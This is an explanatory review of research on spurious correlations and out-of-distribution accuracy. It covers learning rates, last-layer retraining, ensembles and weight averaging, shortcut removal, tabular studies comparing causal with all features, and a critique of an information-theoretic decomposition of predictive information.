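Group DRO, DFR and IRM all add something to ordinary training, such as group labels or a penalty. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent. It uses artificial datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and standard image collections. In one artificial dataset, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the left digit determines the label. The right digit is brighter and matches the label in 97.5% of training images, but it is uninformative at test time.

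Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate on test data without the spurious correlation. Barsbey and colleagues also estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Networks were more likely to depend on the core digit at high learning rates and on the bright digit at low ones. This is useful evidence for claim (b) because the study measured feature use as well as accuracy. The researchers trace the effect to rare training examples where the spurious feature is misleading. With a large learning rate, networks make very confident mistakes on these examples. Such mistakes have a high loss, so the examples can have more influence on training.

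The study also gives a possible reason why large learning rates help on standard image collections, which may contain rare or hidden spurious correlations. But larger rates also separated the classes more clearly in the networks' features and made the networks easier to compress, so the gain in accuracy may not come from lower reliance on spurious features alone.

### From planted features to natural ones

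In an experiment with a planted feature, the researchers know which feature is spurious and can label it in every image. Natural data may contain many unnoticed spurious features, and training a model to ignore one can increase its reliance on another. The researchers also choose how far the correlation weakens or reverses at test time, which largely determines whether lower reliance helps. In Zhang and colleagues' original intensive-care data, the relations that models had learned still held in the new region, so there was nothing to gain from relying less on spurious features.

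Planted features may also be unusually easy to remove. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's output for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer can therefore reduce the background's contribution and leave the bird's almost unchanged. In natural photographs, the setting also affects the animal's lighting, posture and visible size, so the two contributions may be harder to separate. Izmailov and colleagues had little success with DFR on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the spurious feature is a tube that doctors insert as treatment. They suggest that the original network already weighted its features correctly.

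Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to ImageNet networks. Retraining the last layer on objects with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds and on objects pasted onto paintings. It raised accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other depictions that differ from ImageNet mainly in ways other than background.

The researchers then turned to texture, using copies of ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles so that texture no longer indicates the class. Shape bias is the share of images that a network classifies by shape when shape and texture indicate different classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage.

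| Training of the network | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Repainted images | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Both, then photographs again | 20.5 | 76.8 | 25.6 | 42.3 |
| Photographs, then last layer retrained on both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |

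Retraining the last layer on both kinds of image lowered reliance on texture and raised accuracy on both OOD test sets, as claim (b) predicts. But the network with by far the lowest reliance on texture was the least accurate on damaged photographs. The network whose training went back to ordinary photographs relied on texture slightly more than the original network, yet was more accurate on all three test sets. Training on repainted images apparently improved its features in ways that shape bias does not measure.

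## Experiments with many spurious features at once

A model trained on natural images can use dozens of spurious features, and measuring its reliance on one may reveal little about its reliance on the others. When these features usually indicate the same label, changing one may not flip the prediction, because the others still indicate the right label. The flip rate then misses the model's reliance on the changed feature. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with eight planted spurious features, such as a border or a colour tint. The networks used all eight, but in three of five training runs, a test that changed one feature at a time and counted flipped predictions found none of them. A test that measured changes in the score behind each prediction found all eight.

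### Averaging models that use different spurious features

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a model can improve on new data by using more spurious features instead of fewer. Their data model has three classes, and each feature has one value for each class. For example, the background might be floor for dogs, grass for cows and sand for camels. Core features always take the value for the true class, and in training the spurious features do too. In a new environment, each spurious feature independently keeps its link to a class with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise takes one of the three values at random, so it takes the value for each of the two wrong classes with probability *p*/3.

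A model adds up the features it has learned, so each feature in effect has one vote. In the example that Lin and colleagues work through, a model uses two core features and three spurious ones. Given a dog, it is certain to be wrong only if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability 2(*p*/3)³. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the vote is tied at two each and the model is wrong half the time. This has probability 6(*p*/3)³. Ignoring a small amount of noise,

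accuracy = 1 − 2(*p*/3)³ − ½ · 6(*p*/3)³ = 1 − 5*p*³/27

At *p* = 0.9 this is 86.5%. Averaging the model with a second one that uses two other core features and three other spurious ones gives a combined model with four core votes and six spurious votes. At least four of the six spurious votes must go to the same wrong class just to tie with the correct one. The combined model's accuracy is 1 − 2*p*⁵/81 − 17*p*⁶/729, or 97.3% at *p* = 0.9. Neither model has dropped a feature, and spurious features still have 60% of the votes, but each feature's share has halved.

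The table extends the example to other models, with accuracies calculated at *p* = 0.9. In the last column, all spurious features break together and point to the same class.

| Features used | Spurious share of votes (%) | Share of each spurious feature (%) | Accuracy, independent breaks (%) | Accuracy, joint breaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 core, 1 spurious with three votes | 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
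| 2 core, 3 spurious | 60 | 20 | 86.5 | 40.0 |
| Average of two such models, no shared features | 60 | 10 | 97.3 | 40.0 |
| 2 core, 6 spurious | 75 | 12.5 | 80.6 | 40.0 |
| 2 core only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first three models have the same total reliance on spurious features, but their accuracy under independent breaks ranges from 40% to 97%. The fourth model has three more spurious features than the second, with no extra core votes to balance them, and its accuracy is six points lower, so adding spurious features does not help by itself. Averaging helps because it spreads a fixed total reliance over more features. A model that used only the core features would still be best, so the example does not contradict claim (b), that making a given model less reliant on spurious features raises its OOD accuracy.

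The result depends on the features breaking independently. When they break together, six spurious features outweigh four core ones just as three outweigh two, so averaging gives no gain. If the features broke together in a fraction *c* of new environments and independently in the rest, the gain from averaging would be (1 − *c*) × 10.8 points. Even with independent breaks, all six features point to the same wrong class in some environments, so averaging improves expected accuracy but not worst-case accuracy.

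The two models also need to be different and of similar quality. If they share one core feature and one spurious feature, their average scores about 95% instead of 97%. Lin and colleagues calculate that averaging a good model with one that has learned no core features can give a worse result than the good model alone.

### Digits with 32 coloured patches

Lin and colleagues tested the theory on MultiColorMNIST, in which each image contains a handwritten digit and 32 coloured patches. In training, the colour of every patch always matches the digit. At test time, each patch independently takes a random colour with probability *p*. For comparison, they made SingleColorMNIST, where the 32 patches are identical and so always change colour together. They trained small networks from different random starting weights and averaged the networks' outputs.

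| *p* | 32 separate patches: 1 network (%) | 2 networks (%) | 16 networks (%) | Identical patches: 1 network (%) | 16 networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.7 | 78.9 | 86.8 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 64.9 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| 0.9 | 26.7 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time and found that each network relied on a different subset of patches, while their average relied on more of them. When the patches were identical, the networks had no different spurious features to rely on, and averaging 16 networks did no better than using one. A rule that followed only colour would score 37%, 28% and 19% on the identical patches, almost exactly what the networks scored, so the networks seem not to have used the digits' shapes. Averaging can therefore raise OOD accuracy by 15 points even when the models probably rely almost entirely on spurious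 features.

### Averaging the weights of pre-trained and fine-tuned networks

Researchers can also average two networks' weights if both started from the same pre-trained network. WiSE-FT does this with CLIP and a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues compared the results on ImageNet and on five OOD test sets, which include sketches, other artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses.

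| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Average of their weights (WiSE-FT) | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Average, with less confident fine-tuning | 81.6 | 64.9 |

Fine-tuning gained 13 points on ImageNet and lost four on other datasets, while the averaged network kept the gain and beat both of the original networks out of distribution. It also correctly classified many images that both of them got wrong. The voting model predicts such cases. Suppose one network scores a dog as 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for cow because of the grass, and the other scores it as 0.4 for dog and 0.6 for camel because of the brown fur. Averaging the scores gives 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so dog has the highest score. Only about 0.5% of the images in each dataset were ones that both original networks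 got right and the averaged network got wrong.

The last row of the table shows the result of reducing the fine-tuned network's overconfidence on unfamiliar images, which could let it dominate the combined prediction even when it was wrong. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, its average confidence was above 70% but its accuracy was 37%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with softened labels and blended images. This also made the fine-tuned network more accurate on its own, so not all of the gain comes from a better balance between the two networks. Without these training changes, giving the fine-tuned weights a smaller share, chosen separately for each test set, raised average accuracy from 63.0% to 64.1%.

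These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than the coloured patches. Heat maps suggest that the two networks use different parts of an image, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that core features are hard to tell from spurious ones in real data. Averaging could also help by combining different core features, which is how Vuong and colleagues explain the success of ensembles.

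### When networks make the same mistake

An ensemble cannot correct a mistake that all its members make. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, had already suggested that whether members share mistakes depends on the kind of spurious feature. Some features, such as a white background, occur with several classes, and networks that use them tend to disagree. Others are specific to one class, as the sea is to ships, so separately trained networks can all confidently label a plane over water a ship. Şimşek and colleagues expected ensembles to help with features that several classes share.

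In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) gave each digit its own set of background photographs and varied the size of the sets to change how easily networks could learn the background as a shortcut. The test images reassigned these sets among the digits. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks raised OOD accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%, and the share of predictions that matched the background's original digit fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With four backgrounds per digit, the networks followed the background much more often, and averaging raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With 32 or more, single networks already scored above 91%.

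One explanation is that a shortcut made of many separate photographs behaves like many features, and each network memorises some of them better than others. However, the gains depended on the set-up. With a different loss function, the largest was 5 points instead of 17. In another comparison, with 16 backgrounds per digit, one larger network beat an ensemble of two smaller ones by 25 points, despite a similar total number of parameters.

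### Removing one shortcut can expose another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when a method removes only some of a model's shortcuts. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside the car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each independently match the type of car 95% of the time, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

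The table shows how far accuracy falls from its in-distribution level when the background, the object or both are misleading. Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, trains a separate last layer for each known shortcut, using images altered to remove that shortcut. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a given image.

| Method | ID accuracy (%) | Drop, background misleading (points) | Drop, object misleading (points) | Drop, both misleading (points) |
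|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

After ordinary training, accuracy dropped by 69.2 points when the background and the object were both misleading, but the drops with only one of them misleading added up to 26.5. The separate drops understated the model's reliance on each feature because the model could still use the other one. When group DRO had labels only for the background, it cut the background drop by almost three quarters but more than doubled the object drop. With labels only for the object, it reduced the object drop but increased the background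 drop. In both cases, the drop with both features misleading still shrank. CutMix was worse, since it reduced the object drop but increased the other two.

Alavi's theory explains how the drop from one misleading feature can grow even if the model gives that feature no extra weight. In a simple linear model, each feature has a weight of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is how often it agrees with the label in training. The model is right if the features pointing to the correct label have more total weight than those pointing away from it. Suppose the core feature agrees 90% of the time (weight 2.20) and the background and object 95% each (weight 2.94). If only the object is misleading, the total is 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20, and the model is right. Without the background to offset the object, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the model is wrong even though the object's weight hasn't changed.

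If both features are misleading, removing the background improves the total from −3.69 to −0.74. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of features, although it can lower accuracy on other combinations. Networks trained on bird images with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark, behaved as the theory predicts.

| Shortcuts removed | Accuracy, background misleading (%) | Accuracy, watermark misleading (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
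|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | | 85.8 |
| Both | | | 98.2 |

Accuracy fell much more with eight shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered it by 42 points on images where only features from the other four were misleading.

The evidence from natural images is less clear. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet networks use watermarks as a sign of the class "carton", because many training photographs of cartons have one. Adding a watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining its last layer on repainted images, which discourages the use of texture, increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this increase is only three photographs. Most of the other increases on ImageNet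 were also small.

Weight averaging had mixed effects in the same tests. An average of several fine-tuned networks lost less accuracy from watermarks than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet (7.9 points instead of 8.7), but more from swapped backgrounds (7.8 instead of 6.9). On ImageNet-R, it lost 27.5 points instead of 49.5. The averaged networks had also been pre-trained on far more data, so averaging may not have caused these differences. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar trade-off in vision-language models, where fine-tuning on more varied spurious examples helped with unseen ones but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

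### Total reliance, reliance per feature and diversity

A model's total reliance on spurious features determines whether changing some combination of them can make it fail. In both the voting example and Alavi's linear model, no combination can if the core features outweigh all the spurious ones together. A developer therefore doesn't have to remove every shortcut, only enough that the core features outweigh the rest. Testing this directly requires changing all the spurious features at once, which is rarely possible except in datasets where they were planted.

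A model's reliance on one feature predicts what happens when only that feature changes, but it is a poor guide to what happens when several change at once. On UrbanCars, a data-augmentation method called CF+F lost slightly more accuracy than ordinary training when only the background was misleading (16.0 points compared with 15.3), but far less when both spurious features were misleading (19.4 points compared with 69.2). A comparison based only on the background would therefore have wrongly favoured ordinary training.

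Diversity predicts average accuracy over environments in which the features break independently. It is not yet known how often features do so in practice. Moving a wildlife camera from a forest to a desert changes the background, light and vegetation together, so features that look separate may break together. Where features do break separately, claim (a), that models with lower reliance have higher OOD accuracy, can fail in a collection that includes ensembles, because an ensemble can have the same total reliance as its members but be much more accurate. Claim (b) can also fail, even for a single feature. For example, training a model to ignore backgrounds can lower its accuracy in a new environment where backgrounds are still informative and some other feature has changed.

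## Tabular studies that compare causal features with all features

Most of the experiments described so far planted a spurious feature or guessed at one, because photographs don't come with a list of their features. In a table of survey answers or medical records, every column is a named feature, and researchers can choose which columns a model receives. Tabular data are therefore well suited to testing claim (c), that withholding unstable or non-causal inputs from a model raises its OOD accuracy. In a comparison of 16 prediction tasks, withholding non-causal inputs did not raise OOD accuracy on any task, and researchers disagree about why.

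### Sorting features by causal role

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. The table describes six of the tasks.

| Task | Environments | Held-out environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
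|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $56,000 | US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | Education levels | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in presidential elections | US regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass categories | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Insurance types | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Solving a problem at the first attempt (ASSISTments) | Schools | Other schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

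Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for the hospital data, a medical practitioner's advice. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for, and anti-causal if the roles are reversed. The arguably causal set contains the causal features, features that plausibly affect the target, and features that may both affect the target and be affected by it. The full set adds the anti-causal features and any with no obvious causal link to the target.

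For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Diet, exercise, weight and current smoking are only arguably causal, because they affect the risk of diabetes but people also change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are anti-causal, since diabetes makes them more likely.

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model. These included neural networks, group DRO, IRM and gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They tried 50 settings for each kind and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and more than 450,000 others for robustness checks.

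### Accuracy and the drop between environments

On all 16 tasks, models trained on all features had the highest ID and OOD accuracy, or tied for it within the margin of error. In every task, models trained on the arguably causal features did at least as well as those trained on only the causal ones. OOD accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point in the diabetes task, but ranged from about 60% to 80% in the income task.

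The drop in accuracy in new environments was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. A smaller drop might have led supporters of causal features to accept their lower accuracy, but causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting death in hospital, where the models achieved it by predicting the more common outcome for everyone. The drops for all features and for arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

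In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common label. This can happen even if the features are informative. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a risk factor triples them. A person with the risk factor has a 25% probability of disease, so the best prediction is still "healthy" and the risk factor alone adds nothing to accuracy. A symptom that quadruples the odds doesn't change the prediction by itself. But if the two are independent given disease status, a person with both has odds of 12 to 9, or a 57% probability, and the best prediction becomes "diseased".

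This may explain a result that Nastl and Hardt call astounding. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding those features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy. Yet models that used only the anti-causal features were no better in distribution than always guessing the more common label, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution.

Features with no obvious causal link to the target helped too. Nastl and Hardt removed such features one at a time and found that OOD accuracy in the income task fell significantly without marital status or without employer-provided health insurance. Such insurance indicates what kind of job a person has, though it doesn't raise their income, and it apparently does so in New England much as it does elsewhere. Opinions on abortion and gun control helped predict whether people voted, perhaps because these opinions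 identify social groups with similar voting habits across regions.

Automatic methods did no better than sorting features by hand. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, five methods inspired by causal theory, including IRM, never outperformed standard models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data mostly found none. Invariant causal prediction found causes in one of six tasks. Of two older algorithms, one found causes in four of 14 tasks and the other in one. For diabetes, both older algorithms identified only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt regard as a consequence. A newer algorithm, applied to a sample of 1,000 people, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment.

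### Robustness checks and one exception

Sorting features by causal role involves judgement, so Nastl and Hardt tested whether a single mistake could explain their results. They removed each causal feature in turn, and separately added each remaining feature to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. With one exception, no model using a reduced set was significantly more accurate out of distribution than the model using all features.

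The exception was ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a student will solve a problem at the first attempt. Some subsets of the features beat the full set, and all of those lacked the feature that records which skill the problem tests, such as rounding. Leaving out skill raised OOD accuracy even though skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools, and a model can learn little about skills that are rare in its training data.

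The random subsets are a weak test for harmful features in the other tasks. The income task has 23 features, which form about 8 million subsets. If every subset is equally likely, one that lacks a harmful feature will also lack about half of the other 22. Losing useful features could easily hide the benefit of removing the harmful one.

### Why all features might do best

Nastl and Hardt doubt that the assumptions behind the theory of causal predictors hold in data like theirs, though they do not dispute the theory itself. One such assumption is that the data include every direct cause. Nastl and Hardt also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

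The shifts may also have been too mild for causal features alone to do better. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with known causes, effects and confounders, then shifted the variables by increasing amounts. Using all features was best unless the shift affected only the anti-causal features, and even then the shift had to be strong, as in the earlier theoretical calculations.

Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. They argue that if each environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs, for example if one region has more older people but people with the same recorded features have the same chance of a high income. It can fail when the weights depend on the label. In the earlier fever example, an outbreak changes the best prediction for a patient with a fever from "healthy" to "ill".

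Knowledge of causes should help in some tasks. Nastl and Hardt discuss a model that predicted which patients with pneumonia had a low risk of death and could stay at home. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A model trained on these records could therefore treat asthma as a sign of low risk and recommend home care. But keeping only causal features would not necessarily remove asthma, because asthma affected survival by leading to more aggressive treatment. The developer would need to know that the low death rate depended on treatment that patients would not get at home.

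### Causal features with unstable relations to the label

Machlanski and colleagues replied by examining the three tasks in which causal features had done worst compared with all features: income, voting, and public health insurance for people on low incomes. The original study had plotted the concept shift of individual features, which is how much the probability of the label given the feature changes between environments. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal showed the largest shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking in the insurance task. Many non-causal features showed little or no shift.

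Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unmeasured confounders disturb the relations. They argue that the all-features models did better because the additional features were stable. In their small simulation, described in the first section, the ranking reverses when the non-causal relation changes sign. They add that measurement noise can make a recorded cause a poor predictor even if its true effect never changes.

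However, a large shift in a single feature does not show that it was mislabelled. Suppose two independent causes, A and B, produce an outcome exactly when both are present. If B is present in 80% of people in one environment and 20% in another, the probability of the outcome given A falls from 80% to 20%. A is still a cause, and the rule that produces the outcome has not changed. A predictor that used both causes would be right every time in both environments. The plots therefore do not show whether a shift comes from a wrong label, a missing cause, or another recorded cause whose frequency changed.

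The reply and the original study agree that the recorded causes did not have the stable relations that the theory requires. The study also tested only one part of claim (c). Nastl and Hardt withheld features for being non-causal, which did not help. They did not select features to withhold based on instability, so the random subsets excluded unstable features only by chance.

### Hidden confounders and their proxies

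Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label. In the food stamp data, for example, a state's economic policies might affect both household income and food stamp use. If the confounder's distribution differs between states, the relation between recorded causes and the label differs too. A non-causal feature can then help because it carries information about the confounder.

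One of their simulations shows how this works. A hidden variable *U* affects an input *X* and a target *Y*:

*X* = 0.3*U* + noise

*Y* = *X* − 2*U* + noise

The mean of *U* is −2 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 0 or 4 in new environments. For the calculations below, *U* has variance 1 within each environment, both noise terms have variance 1, and the proxy is *U* plus noise of variance 1. The table gives expected squared errors.

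| Mean of *U* | True causal effect of *X* | Regression on *X* | Regression on *X* and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 (training) | 21.0 | 14.8 | 4.1 |
| 0 (new) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 4 (new) | 69.0 | 37.6 | 5.3 |

The true effect of *X* is 1, but a regression on *X* alone gives it a coefficient of −1.07, because *X* also reflects *U*. Yet when the mean of *U* is 4, a predictor with the correct coefficient has almost twice the error of the ordinary regression. Adding the proxy cuts the regression's error from 37.6 to 5.3, even though the proxy does not affect *Y*. This gain depends on the proxy's relation to *U* staying the same. If that relation reversed in a new environment, the proxy would itself be a spurious feature.

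Reddy and colleagues give evidence that such confounding is common. In eight of the TableShift datasets, they estimated that four distributions all changed between environments: those of the inputs, the label, the label given the inputs, and the inputs given the label. A shift in a hidden confounder would have these effects, but so would separate changes in the population and in the rules that produce the label. They also asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible confounders, but these candidates are plausible rather than measured.

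### Splitting up predictive information

Reddy and colleagues use the predictive information I(Y; Ŷ), the mutual information between the true label Y and the prediction Ŷ, to explain why ordinary training works and why extra features help. They split it into parts that depend on the environment E and on φ, the representation from which the model computes its prediction.

The derivation uses the chain rule for mutual information, I(A; B, C) = I(A; B) + I(A; C | B), in three steps:

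1. The prediction is computed from φ, so it holds no information about Y that φ lacks. This gives I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Y; φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ). The last term is the residual, the information about the label that the representation contains but the prediction loses.
2. Expanding I(Y; φ, E) in both possible orders gives I(Y; φ) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ).
3. Expanding I(φ; Y, E) in both possible orders gives I(Y; φ) = I(φ; Y | E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y).

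The term I(φ; Y | E) is the conditional informativeness, or how much the representation reveals about the label within an environment. I(Y; E) is the label shift and I(φ; E) the feature shift. The remaining terms are the concept shift, I(Y; E | φ), and the variation, I(φ; E | Y). Averaging the results of steps 2 and 3 and substituting into step 1 gives the full decomposition:

I(Y; Ŷ) = conditional informativeness − residual + ½(label shift − concept shift) + ½(feature shift − variation)

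This equation is correct. Steps 2 and 3 also imply that the two bracketed differences are always equal, since each is I(Y; φ) minus the conditional informativeness.

### Whether the shift terms cancel

Reddy and colleagues also state that the four shift terms cancel if a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the label, and the inputs either all cause the label or are all caused by it. Predictive information would then equal conditional informativeness minus the residual. They therefore conclude that generalisation requires learning relationships specific to each environment, and that removing information about the environment, as some methods do, is the wrong goal.

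For inputs that cause the label, the proof relies on two inequalities:

variation ≥ feature shift

label shift ≥ concept shift

The first makes (feature shift − variation) zero or negative, and the second makes (label shift − concept shift) zero or positive. But the two differences are equal, so both inequalities can hold only if both differences are zero. The proof therefore assumes the cancellation it is meant to prove. If the label causes the inputs, both inequalities are reversed and the same problem arises.

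The inequalities come from the rule that conditioning on a common effect in a causal diagram can create an association between its causes. But conditioning can also remove an existing association. The table shows two cases. In the first, a single fair coin flip determines the input, the label and the environment. In the second, the model follows colour, as in ColoredMNIST, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. The two labels are equally common, as are the two colours and the two environments.

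| Quantity (bits) | Input, label and environment coincide | Colour reverses between environments |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional informativeness | 0 | 0.53 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 |
| Label shift | 1 | 0 |
| Concept shift | 0 | 0.53 |
| Feature shift | 1 | 0 |
| Variation | 0 | 0.53 |
| Predictive information, full formula | 1 | 0 |
| Predictive information if the shift terms cancelled | 0 | 0.53 |

The first case violates the inequality between variation and feature shift by one full bit, so adding a little noise would not make the inequality hold. It also fits the required causal structure. The environment can set a hidden variable, the hidden variable can set the input, and the label can be 1 only when both the hidden variable and the input are 1.

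In the colour case, the confounder has no direct link to the label, but adding a weak one would barely change the figures. This case matters more here because colour is a typical spurious feature, informative within each environment but useless to a single model used in both. The shift terms measure this difference, and assuming that they cancel would make colour look helpful.

The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, apparently without a repair. The slides for the talk, *When Shifts Happen*, still present both inequalities and the cancellation as a theorem, and the abstract still describes the conclusion as proved. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a companion paper by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), argues that boosted trees generalise well because they implicitly identify suitable environments. The slides for that paper start from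 the same cancelled formula, so its argument needs either a different foundation or an explicit assumption that the terms cancel.

Adding informative non-causal features also does not always lower concept shift. Suppose a hidden variable has four equally common values, which set an extra feature and the label to (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first two values occur only in one environment and the last two only in the other. Without the extra feature, there is no concept shift, because the label has the same distribution in both environments. The extra feature equals the label in one environment and is its opposite in the other, so including it raises the concept shift to one bit. Proxies can reduce concept shift, as in the regression example, but this has to be checked.

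### Estimates that exceed their maximum

The shift terms could still nearly cancel in particular datasets. For the inputs in the eight TableShift datasets, Reddy and colleagues' estimates of feature shift and variation differ by at most about 0.05, so the terms nearly cancel there if those estimates are right.

However, their estimates of concept shift lie between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets. Concept shift cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label, which is at most 1 bit for a binary label. The estimates also break the chain rule, which requires feature shift minus variation to equal label shift minus concept shift. For food stamps, the first difference is 0.108 − 0.126 = −0.018 and the second is 0.030 − 2.118 = −2.088.

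If the other three estimates are accurate, the chain rule implies a concept shift of about 0.05 for food stamps, 0.10 for income and 0.42 for public health insurance. The error may come from the estimator, which measures distances between neighbouring data points and suits continuous variables better than labels and categories. The published values are not evidence that concept shift is large in these datasets.

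### Five methods on three sets of features

Reddy and colleagues also trained models with five methods on Nastl and Hardt's three sets of features. One method, V-REx, penalises differences in average loss between training environments. The accuracies in the table are averaged over datasets and come from the conference slides.

| Method | ID, causal (%) | ID, arguably causal (%) | ID, all (%) | OOD, causal (%) | OOD, arguably causal (%) | OOD, all (%) |
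|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.24 | 84.84 | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 80.51 | 81.93 | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 80.92 | 83.76 | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM | 67.91 | 68.22 | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 54.39 | 62.32 | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Moving from causal to arguably causal features raised OOD accuracy for every method, by 1.8 to 6.9 points. Adding the remaining features had a smaller and less consistent effect. XGBoost gained 0.3 points and IRM 1.9, while the neural network lost 0.6, group DRO 1.2 and V-REx 0.5. Most of the accuracy lost by selecting only causal features came from leaving out features that may well be causes. These averages give little support to a general rule for or against using features that are probably not causes.

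Of the three methods that lost OOD accuracy when given more features, Group DRO and V-REx also lost ID accuracy, by 5.4 and 2.6 points. Spurious features would normally raise ID accuracy, so these two methods probably trained badly on the larger feature set. Only the neural network shows the pattern that claim (c) predicts, with ID accuracy rising by 1.7 points while OOD accuracy fell. Its OOD loss is small enough that it could be due to chance or to the choice of settings.

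Differences in tuning may explain why Nastl and Hardt found no such losses. They chose the best of 50 settings for each method, whereas these figures average over five random settings. Reddy and colleagues also ran a tuned comparison on five datasets with all features. The neural network averaged 80.9% out of distribution, group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. IRM was still unreliable after tuning. On diabetes, its ID accuracy averaged 42.5% with a standard deviation of 36.5 points between training runs, compared with a steady 87.7% for the neural network. IRM's low average is therefore better evidence about unstable training than about the value of invariance.

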